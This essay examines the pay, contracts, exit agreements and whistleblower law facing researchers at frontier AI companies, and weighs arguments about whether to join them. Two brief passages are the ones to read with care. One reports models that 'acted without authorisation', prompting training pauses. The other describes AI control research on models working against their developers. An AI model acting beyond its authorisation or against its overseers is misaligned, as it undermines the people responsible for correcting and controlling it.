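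Workers therefore receive 80 per cent of their contribution when *e* is 4, 67 per cent when it is 2 and half when it is 1. Caldwell and colleagues report that most estimates of *e* lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. They warn that such figures do not measure how much employers actually underpay. A minimum wage, fairness norms or the need to motivate staff can keep pay above the level the formula gives, and some employers bargain with each worker instead of setting one wage.

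Nobody seems to have estimated *e* for a frontier AI company. At Anthropic, *e* will be low if many researchers consider the company the only acceptable employer, because they will stay for less than a rival would pay them. It will be high if most would move to OpenAI for a slightly better offer. In that case, the few who would never move benefit from their colleagues' willingness to leave, because a company that pays everyone alike can't cut the pay of those few without cutting everyone's.

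A company that many people condemn may also face a low elasticity of labor supply (*e*), because each extra hire tends to object more strongly than the last. The company may leave a post empty because filling it would mean raising everyone's pay.

### What better alternatives do to wages

Wage records can show the effect of some limits on where people will work, though they don't show people's moral objections. Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, used German records to estimate each worker's alternatives from the jobs that similar people held. A worker probably has many options if people with the same characteristics work in many industries and places, and few if nearly all of them do the same job in the same town.

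Caldwell and Danieli estimated how job options affect pay in Germany by comparing people who worked in the same industry but lived near different other industries. When one of those other industries grew nationally, people living near it gained options for reasons unconnected with their own employer. Having 10 per cent more options raised wages by about 1.7 per cent. Differences in options explained roughly a fifth of the gender wage gap, because women were less able or willing to commute far or move.

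Refusing to work for certain employers reduces a person's job options, much as refusing a long commute does. If the German estimate held for so large a change, an engineer like Daniel, who ruled out 70 per cent of his remaining openings, would earn about 18 per cent less. That may overstate the effect of a private objection, because an employer can guess from an applicant's address which other jobs are too far away but can't guess which rivals the applicant objects to.

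The first alternative to a current employer may matter most. In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen combined randomised pay changes for Uber drivers with a natural experiment in access to a competing platform. Access to that competitor nearly doubled *e*, the responsiveness of drivers' labour supply to Uber's pay. Under the formula, the share of drivers' contribution that Uber could keep fell from 68 per cent to about 50 per cent. The exact figures are unlikely to apply to AI companies, because researchers cannot change employers as easily as drivers can switch apps between trips.

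Workers also have to know what other jobs are available. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon used the fact that people often hear about jobs from former coworkers to separate changes in what Danish workers knew about other jobs from changes in their productivity. Caldwell and Danieli cite the study as evidence that outside jobs affect wages. They also cite research that found that changes in the value of being unemployed had no effect on wages, which suggests that threatening to quit does little to raise wages unless the worker has another job to go to.

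### Bargaining with the only acceptable employer

Employers often negotiate individually with the researchers they most want. In these negotiations, a researcher's own alternatives matter more than her colleagues'. Suppose Nadia's work is worth $500,000 a year to the only company she finds acceptable, and a rival offers her $400,000. If she were willing to take the rival's job, she and the company would have $100,000 to divide, and an equal split would give her $450,000.

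Suppose she thinks the rival is dangerous, so its offer is worth only $150,000 to her. She and the company then have $350,000 to divide. If they split it equally, she gets $175,000 on top of the $150,000, for a salary of $325,000. That is $125,000 a year less than she would earn if she had no objection to the rival.

In general, her pay is *u* + *s*(*v* − *u*), where *v* is the value of her work to the company, *u* is her outside option and *s* is her share of the gain. With an equal split, each dollar lost from her outside option lowers her pay by 50 cents. If she negotiates badly and gets only a quarter of the gain, her pay is $425,000 without the objection and about $238,000 with it. An offer of work she is morally neutral about can reduce the loss. If a hospital software firm would pay her $250,000, an equal split with the company gives her $375,000.

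These results depend on the company knowing her views. If it knows about the $400,000 offer but not her objection, it will expect her to take the offer and will agree to about $450,000, so her objection won't lower her pay.

Suppose the company doesn't know whether she objects to the rival, and it makes one final offer. If it offers just over $400,000, she accepts either way, and the company gains nearly $100,000. If it offers just over $150,000, it gains nearly $350,000 if she objects and nothing if she doesn't, because she leaves. The low offer has the higher expected gain whenever the company puts the chance that she objects above 100/350, or about 29 per cent.

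Rare skills make that gamble less attractive. If Nadia's work is worth $1 million and the rival still offers $400,000, the threshold rises to 600/850, or 71 per cent. The company now loses much more if it misjudges her views, so it needs to be fairly sure of them before making the low offer.

Candidates can reveal their views by signing open letters, resigning in protest or telling an interviewer why they would never work for a competitor. This evidence of commitment may help them get a job at a company with a mission, but it also shows the company that they have few alternatives. Fixed salary bands give candidates some protection, since the company cannot pay less than the bottom of the band.

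A second acceptable bidder helps even more. If another company that Nadia accepts values her work at $480,000, the two can bid her pay up to about that amount, and her opinion of the original rival no longer affects her pay. According to Epoch AI, companies bid so hard for top AI researchers because one person's improvement to a model can reach everyone who uses it. Computing power is also limited, so a company cannot replace a researcher who knows which experiments to run with two who are merely very good. Small differences in ability can therefore lead to huge differences in pay. Competition between companies protects junior applicants much less, because a company can usually find another applicant.

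### Pay gaps between companies, nonprofits, government and universities

For someone who refuses to work at any frontier AI company, the best alternative research job is often at a nonprofit, a public body or a university. The pay figures below are not directly comparable, because only the first includes stock.

| Employer and job | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company, most researchers | About $1 million | Epoch AI's estimate of total pay |
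| Anthropic, alignment research | $350,000 to $500,000 | Advertised salary |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000 to $503,000 | Advertised salary |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, red team | £65,000 to £145,000 | Most offers, including allowance |
| University, postdoctoral researcher | About $50,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |

METR's salaries largely overlap with Anthropic's, so most of the gap in total pay comes from stock. Someone who gives up a typical frontier package for a job at METR loses about half a million dollars a year or more on paper. The British institute's top figure is well below the bottom of METR's range. These gaps alone don't show that employers are exploiting people who lack alternatives, because nonprofits and governments may be unable to pay more.

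Universities used to compete more strongly with industry for AI researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 of these researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching their academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1 per cent of annual earnings rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, so the gap grew fivefold.

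Most researchers earned far less than that. Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry earned about $158,000 on average and women $113,000, compared with $93,000 and $77,000 in universities. The study counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI and related fields than in any other field, so it includes many who never worked on frontier models.

Researchers who moved from a university to industry earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists in general, the gap was 23 per cent. Because both groups changed jobs, the comparison excludes the raise that people tend to get from any move. But those who left for industry had presumably received attractive offers, so not every professor who stays gives up a 63 per cent premium. The current gap at the top is probably wider than the study found, because its data end before the release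 of ChatGPT and leave out unexercised stock options.

Moving from a university to industry can also make it harder to return. Three years after leaving, researchers published about 64 per cent fewer papers than those who had moved between universities, and universities rely heavily on publications when they hire. About 70 per cent of those who left stayed in industry over the following five years. Some probably did not want to go back, but someone who joins a company planning to return to a university if the company's conduct worsens may find returning harder than she expected.

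Publications also attract offers from companies. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

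One likely reason is that a published paper shows other employers what its author can do. A company that keeps its research secret may therefore weaken its staff's bargaining position, intentionally or not. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year because researchers publish less after moving to top firms.

### What a person loses by leaving

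The terms of a job can make leaving it more costly than turning down the offer would have been. The largest cost is often forfeited stock. Stock usually vests, or becomes the employee's property, in instalments over several years. A researcher whose $2 million grant vests evenly over four years and who resigns after one year keeps $500,000 and forfeits $1.5 million.

Many companies also make new employees wait for the first instalment of their equity. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI cut this wait from the industry-standard 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait entirely. The company's applications chief, Fidji Simo, said the change would encourage new employees to take risks. It also means that an employee who discovers in her third month that her team works for a customer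 she objects to would lose less money by leaving.

Unvested stock discourages employees from leaving for a nonprofit more than from moving to a rival frontier company, because only the rival can replace the forfeited stock with its own.

Even vested stock can be hard to sell. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so staff usually have to wait for the company to organise a sale, and the company may control who can take part. Staff who expect a stock market listing soon have a reason to stay until they know how their shares will be treated. Some grants vest fully only after the employee has worked long enough and the company has listed. The contract determines what employees keep if they have worked long enough but leave before the listing.

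Someone whose savings are mostly in the company's shares also has a reason not to criticise it before its stock market listing. Insiders often have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell. An expected listing may therefore delay resignations and then lead to several at once. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta do not face this wait, because shares in Alphabet and Meta already trade publicly.

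A non-compete clause forbids an employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses against ordinary employees. Many other American states do, within limits, and a federal attempt to ban them failed in court in 2024. Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce a clause if it goes no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. AI changes so quickly that much of what a researcher knows can go out of date during six months away. Depending on its wording, a non-compete may still allow her to join a university or a safety nonprofit.

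For some foreign workers, leaving an employer can mean leaving the country. The H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, lets its holder work only for an employer that has sponsored her. If she resigns, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different immigration status or leave. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can sponsor people outside the annual quota, but a researcher who got her visa that way usually has to go through the quota before she can move to a company.

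About 45 per cent of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born in the US, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Many of the others were probably citizens or permanent residents, so the share with employer-tied visas was smaller than 55 per cent. Britain's Skilled Worker visa also depends on a sponsoring employer, but its Global Talent visa does not.

Confidentiality agreements forbid people to reveal particular information, such as how a company trains its models. They usually still apply after someone leaves, and can make it hard to explain a resignation or describe past work to a new employer. Non-disparagement agreements can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts.

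The difference can be smaller in practice than in law. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, one participant who had signed several confidentiality agreements with OpenAI defended them as normal. Another replied that people who sign them often say almost nothing about the company because they are unsure what they may reveal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used vested equity to keep departing employees silent. The company later admitted that it may have told them they had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep that equity, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox report that made the terms public. According to Vox, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

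That secrecy made the threat more effective, because someone deciding whether to sign could not easily find out whether anyone had refused or what had happened to them. Vox also found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to consult a lawyer.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Time reported that about $2 million of equity was at stake. In the discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he expected to give up would have made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

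Others in the discussion disagreed about whether refusing to sign was worth the money lost. One asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another argued that a promise not to criticise a major AI company should probably disqualify someone from leading work in AI safety, and especially from policy jobs. If employers in the field agree, a person who signs protects her savings but has fewer jobs open to her afterwards.

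Vox's first report came out in mid-May. On 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it.

Four days later, Vox published leaked documents. Business Insider reported that they showed Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that contained provisions for reclaiming equity. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read or remembered the provisions. Fortune (2025) later reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known.

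OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and to release people from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his vested equity despite his refusal to sign. But OpenAI did not say in its statement whether its critics could take part in future share sales, and equity is worth much less to someone who can't sell it.

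OpenAI says it never carried out its threat to take back vested equity, but the threat could work as long as people believed it might and signed. An employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", so the case is not good evidence that these terms are common. It shows, however, that even stock an employee has already earned can make it harder to speak freely after leaving.

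### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that existing law did little for them because ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

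In 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's non-disclosure agreements (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Financial regulation restricts agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, said he was concerned that OpenAI's agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures.

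California has since passed a law specifically for frontier AI. Since January 2026, it has protected employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger outside her own duties may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

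A federal bill would cover more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them.

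New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for reports about AI companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* notes that the state's RAISE Act will also require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents from 1 January 2027. Such laws may indirectly help whistleblowers, because an employee who reveals that a company failed to report an incident would then be reporting a violation of the law, which ordinary whistleblower laws are more likely to cover.

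British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety through the proper channels, even if nobody has broken the law. In the European Union, the AI Act extends general whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act.

Even when a law applies, it can be hard to prove why someone lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. California's law makes retaliation easier for covered employees to prove. If one shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

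## Arguments for and against joining a company one thinks may do harm

A researcher who leaves a frontier AI company can lose her unvested stock and some of her freedom to speak, so she has good reason to settle her doubts about the company before she joins. Some people with serious doubts join anyway because they hope to make the company less dangerous from the inside. Critics reply that these people will mostly help the company succeed. Nearly all of the written debate is about catastrophic risk, although someone who objects to weapons or surveillance would face many of the same questions.

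### Reasons to join

The case for joining is strongest for safety roles. Some safety research, such as checking a new model's safeguards before release, needs access to that model. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote shortly before joining a frontier company's safety team, adds that insiders can have influence more directly. An outsider's idea improves a model only if someone at the company reads about it and decides to use it, whereas an employee has a manager whose job includes arguing for her work. If very powerful systems are only a few years away, outside ideas also have less time to reach the people building those systems.

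The same essay acknowledges that most promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the companies and reached them later. Its example is AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered and which looks for ways to use a model safely even if the model is working against its developers. Access to frontier models therefore seems to matter more for testing and applying ideas than for coming up with them.

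Employees may also influence a company's decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave and he got his job back. But they used their power to support their chief executive rather than to slow him down. The following spring, several senior safety staff left because they thought the company was neglecting their work. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture. A commenter on its advice, who had reported a bullying manager at a media company when he was 23, warned that challenging an employer from the inside is very stressful even when it works.

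There is some more recent evidence that employees have influence. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Nolan, the request was partly why OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. The effect was limited, since on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

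A third hope is that a careful company will improve the whole industry, though competitors may copy its exceptions as well as its rules. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which tied developing more capable models to stronger safeguards, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But all three companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and *Have we already lost?* points out that even Anthropic's policy is now substantially less strict.

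### Reasons to stay away

The main argument against joining is that most jobs at a frontier AI company help it build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. 80,000 Hours considers this a very strong argument but describes some complications. If AI research slowed down while factories kept making chips, researchers could later use the accumulated chips to progress much faster, and society would have less time to adapt to each new model. Speeding up an unusually responsible company might also keep less cautious ones from getting ahead. That can't be true of every company, as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out, but the staff of several companies could each believe it about their own.

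Safety roles have some of the same drawbacks, because alignment research can also advance capabilities. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can also move a safety researcher to work she never agreed to. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

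A respected safety researcher also makes her employer look more responsible. The company can mention her team when it recruits, raises money or argues against regulation, whether or not it follows the team's advice. She may not notice, since she is not in every meeting where someone uses her research to reassure an investor.

Joining can also change a person's judgement. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one adviser said that people at these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected wishful thinking and pressure to conform. Another could imagine a new employee coming to dismiss the risk without hearing any argument she would have accepted before she joined. This effect is hard to verify, because the companies also attract people who are already optimistic, and someone who changes her mind may have learned something.

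Some senior staff remain worried. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Yet both continued to work there. Pay and colleagues may affect what people are willing to do about the risk more than how large they think it is.

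### Whether someone else would do the work anyway

Many people, including some of the computer science students who applied to companies they had doubts about, argue that someone else will do a job if they refuse it. How much this matters depends on who else is available and what that person would otherwise be doing.

Suppose a capabilities researcher would do 110 units of harmful work in a year and the next-best candidate would do 100. If the company always fills the post, hiring the first researcher adds 10 units of harm. If there is instead a 30 per cent chance that the post stays empty when she declines, the expected harm without her is 70 per cent of 100, or 70 units. Hiring her then adds 40 units, four times as much as when the post is always filled.

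The replacement would also do something else if she took the job. Let *h* be the harm she would do, *r* the harm her replacement would do in the same post, *p* the chance that the company finds a replacement, and *x* the harm the replacement would do in another job. Then

added harm = *h* − *pr* + *px*

If the replacement would prevent harm in the other job, *x* is negative.

| What the replacement would do elsewhere | Harm she adds if the post is always filled | Harm she adds if it has a 30% chance of staying empty |
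|---|---|---|
| Harmless work | 10 | 40 |
| 60 units of harm at a rival company | 70 | 82 |
| Prevent 50 units of harm at a safety nonprofit | −40 | 5 |

In the last row, she reduces total harm by joining if the company would certainly have filled the post, because she stops it from taking someone away from safety work. If she would otherwise prevent 30 units of harm at a nonprofit, she would give that up by joining, so every figure in the table rises by 30 and the −40 becomes −10. The calculation could go further, since someone else might have filled the replacement's other job.

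80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. It also gives two reasons to doubt that good candidates are easy to replace. An offer is some evidence that the company expects the recipient to do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring at these companies suggest that they are short of talent.

A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2024 advice argued that a safety-conscious engineer might do the same job more safely than her replacement. Suppose she would do 90 units of harm in the job, her replacement would do 100, and the replacement's other job is harmless. Taking the job reduces expected harm by 10 units if the company would always fill the post, but increases it by 20 if there is a 30 per cent chance that the post would stay empty. It reduces harm only if that chance is below 10 per cent. Being more careful than other applicants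 is therefore a good reason to take a harmful job only when the company has no trouble filling it.

Replaceability also weakens the case for safety roles. If a company will always fill a post, and one researcher would prevent 110 units of harm while the next candidate would prevent 100, hiring the first prevents only 10 more units. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that far more people want to join the companies' safety teams than they can hire, and that the next candidate may be nearly as good. A beginner may therefore reduce risk only slightly by joining such a team. A senior researcher who can supervise others is probably harder to replace.

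Another argument for taking a capabilities role is that one person makes almost no difference to such a large field. An adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more would increase the total by 1/6,000. But most of those authors were not building frontier models, and another adviser argued that a few top researchers account for a large part of the field's progress. Even a tiny share of responsibility for a catastrophe could outweigh the good that most people do in their careers.

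In these calculations, only the total amount of harm matters. 80,000 Hours points to a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would otherwise do it. Someone who robs a house just before another burglar arrives is still responsible for the robbery. Many participants in the second Zurich experiment, where refusing the immoral job prevented no harm, seem to have felt this way. A person with this view could turn down a capabilities role even if taking it would reduce total harm.

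The principle is harder to apply when nobody knows whether the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours thinks it would be too extreme to rule out every action that might cause harm, even when the action is part of a plan to do more good. But it is wary of people who accept a harmful job now because they expect to do good later, since they could justify almost anything that way.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

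80,000 Hours first published its advice on working at these companies in June 2023. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety and didn't recommend one over the others. It considered advancing AI capabilities probably harmful overall, but thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. For people early in their careers, it generally considered the skills and connections gained from a job more important than its direct effects.

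80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the advice because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for frontier AI companies. It published the new version that August. The overall verdict, "it's complicated", is similar to the earlier one, but the details are more cautious. The new version describes Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI's exit agreements, and the reports that the company had not given a safety team the computing power it had publicly promised. It also warns that high pay can keep people in a job after they think they should leave, and notes that there are many more good alternatives than before.

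The 2023 version said that good employees could become part of a company's "conscience". The 2024 version still expresses this hope, but treats such influence as a bonus rather than a reason to join. It also advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Protecting powerful models from theft, for instance, is probably useful even at an irresponsible company, whereas working in its communications department is not.

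Some readers thought the new advice was still too permissive. One worried that people who consider themselves smart and moral would read it as permission, and suggested telling 95 per cent of those who could get such a job not to take it. Another quoted an interview on 80,000 Hours' own podcast in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that people could take genuine safety roles at a company they had checked carefully. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fears to build frontier systems to gain experience or influence.

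Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the same discussion to a reader who wanted safety work to avoid advancing capabilities. He thought projects should be judged by how much they improve safety relative to capabilities. For example, an honest model is more useful to customers, but he thought it would be silly for nobody to work on reducing deception. When the reader suggested keeping the results of such research away from frontier AI companies, Nanda answered that safety research only matters if the companies use it, and that researchers learn a lot from seeing whether it works in practice.

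The advice has had only light edits since that rewrite, and most of its material on individual companies still dates from 2024. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, partly because it thought companies could plausibly develop it by 2030. In July 2026 it removed senior and mid-career jobs unrelated to transformative AI from its job board and slightly widened the criteria for junior ones (80,000 Hours, *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). These changes direct more readers towards AI but do not make the frontier companies any more acceptable as employers.

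80,000 Hours also discloses a connection with the companies it assesses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers may want to compare the advice with the views of people without such ties, though the connection doesn't show that the advice is biased.

### What its advisers disagreed about

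To prepare the original advice, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven answered anonymously. 80,000 Hours had chosen people with a range of views, so the answers show what well-informed people disagreed about, but not how common each opinion was.

They disagreed mainly about how much harm it does to speed up AI. One thought that hastening humanity's destruction completely outweighed any benefit from learning about the technology or influencing colleagues. Another thought that people who worry about AI risk pay too much attention to this harm, because one engineer's contribution is usually small and she could easily outweigh it by helping the company do better safety research or by gaining experience. A third listed considerations on both sides and advised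 against being confident in any answer.

They also disagreed about which companies and which kinds of work were acceptable. One thought that working for a large company could be worthwhile if it built trust between rivals, because companies that trusted each other could agree on rules. Another called it extremely irresponsible to speed up "friendly" companies in the hope that they would build powerful AI first. Some cared more about whether the work stayed secret than about who the employer was, since published advances help every competitor. Secrecy conflicts with the usual view that research should be open, and with the interests of researchers who need publications to get their next job.

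Advisers agreed more about precautions. Several who were open to capabilities roles recommended that employees keep friends outside the company who worry about AI risk, or make sure they can afford to leave. These precautions make it easier to leave a harmful job but don't reduce the harm done before then.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide the character and values of its model, Claude. He publicly explained his reasons and answered objections. His case is unusual because he agrees with much of what the critics believe. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

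He wasn't sure the job would reduce that risk much. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore the values their developers wrote down, in which case writing better values would not help. He decided it was worth trying because the work suited his background and he wanted to see how AI development worked in practice after years of writing about it from a distance.

The first objection he considers is that Anthropic does more harm than good. He tentatively thinks it does more good, because a frontier company can share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He acknowledges that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that he is less certain than he would like to be.

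Carlsmith also thinks a person can do good at a harmful organisation. By default, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, but her own work may do enough good to offset that. He knows people doing safety work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. This argument supports his job better than it supports a capabilities role, whose whole purpose is to help the employer achieve its main aim.

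A public critique of Anthropic, which relies partly on anonymous sources, argues that nobody should trust the company to act well when doing so becomes expensive. It says that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and others the impression that the company would not advance the frontier, but later released models that did. It also says that the company dropped a written commitment to plan for a pause in training without announcing the change, and lobbied to weaken safety laws while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. The critic doubts that the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors has enough power or independence to hold its leaders to their promises.

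Some Anthropic staff have replied that staying behind the frontier was a general aim at the time, not an explicit promise. The critic also concedes that other frontier companies behave worse, which fits Carlsmith's view that the industry would be worse without Anthropic. But the critique weakens any argument for joining that depends on the company making large sacrifices later, and Carlsmith is also wary of such arguments.

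The critic's advice is also narrower than the accusations might suggest. The critic asks people considering non-safety roles to reconsider, and current staff to press for stronger governance or consider giving up work that advances general capabilities, but doesn't ask everyone in a safety role to leave. Someone could therefore accept most of the critique and still take Carlsmith's job, although they should expect less from their employer.

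Another objection is that the world's greatest need is to restrain AI development, and that people can campaign for this better from outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important and would support the right kind of global ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to build it safely. But he argues that a pause would mainly give researchers time to work on safety, so somebody has to do that work. He adds that insiders can promote restraint too, for example by sharing evidence of danger. Insiders did so in the July 2026 letter, though the letter doesn't show that they would have achieved less as outsiders.

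Carlsmith thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise do it. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company, and it has the same weaknesses. If Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, the harm they do partly results from its decision to compete. But Carlsmith thinks some competitors would move quickly whatever Anthropic did, so it need not shut down unilaterally.

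### Whether too many safety researchers work at Anthropic

Carlsmith also took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk. These people may come to think alike, or become reluctant to criticise a company where so many of their friends work. If the company changed for the worse, a large part of the field would be working there. He replied that his opportunity at Anthropic was better than those elsewhere and that working near like-minded colleagues has advantages, but he admitted that he was making the concentration worse.

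*AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* argues that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. Google has many talented staff and owns its computers, so it may build the most capable models. Anthropic rents computing power and could run into trouble if its suppliers became competitors. Anthropic is also a more pleasant place to do safety research, which could attract people who would be more useful elsewhere.

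The best way to distribute researchers across teams depends partly on how a team's output grows with its size. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the 26th member of a small team adds about twice as much as the 101st member of a large one, so new people should join the small team. If talented colleagues make each other much more productive, the large team may be the better choice. In the discussion that followed, some people defended concentrating researchers for this reason. One of them also guessed that Anthropic gave its safety researchers more computing power.

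Others disagreed about which company was easier to influence. One thought Google DeepMind was so large and bureaucratic that nobody could fix its culture, while Anthropic might become the one really good frontier company. Another pointed out that Google DeepMind had done more public work on international coordination. Publication makes the choice of company less important, because any company can use a published method if it has someone able to apply it and managers who want to.

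*AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* says the choice between these two companies matters less than the choice between a frontier company and an outside organisation. After an AI disaster, the public might regard anyone who had worked for a frontier company as corrupted, much as climate campaigners might distrust a former oil company employee who had tried to cut the company's emissions. A commenter replied that several people had already moved from frontier companies to senior jobs in government and nonprofits. Those moves came before any such disaster, so they don't show whether people could still make them after one.

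### Speech, money and implied endorsement

Carlsmith was used to writing publicly, so he agreed on the rules with Anthropic in advance. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can write about anything else, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He expects some informal pressure and would see a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. Hubinger and Marks have also written bluntly about the risk of extinction while working at Anthropic. A junior applicant may find it harder to negotiate such terms. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that the restrictions vary widely between companies.

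Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with his colleagues, to guard against his views changing for bad reasons. He also published many of his beliefs about AI before he joined, so other people can compare them with what he writes later. But he refuses to promise that he will never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because those opinions might be right.

Carlsmith's answer about money is less reassuring. He planned to accept Anthropic stock, at least at first, while managing his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the stock lose its value. He wanted to be able to give money away, but also mentioned his own security and his family. If a safety evaluator held $2 million in stock and advised her company to delay a model, a delay that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost her $400,000.

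One critic told Carlsmith that anyone who judges whether a company's systems are safe should not have so much to lose from finding them unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that he had hardly ever noticed his own stock affecting what he argued for at work. Another participant pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought his friends and his status at work biased him much more. That is a reason to worry about those influences as well as the stock.

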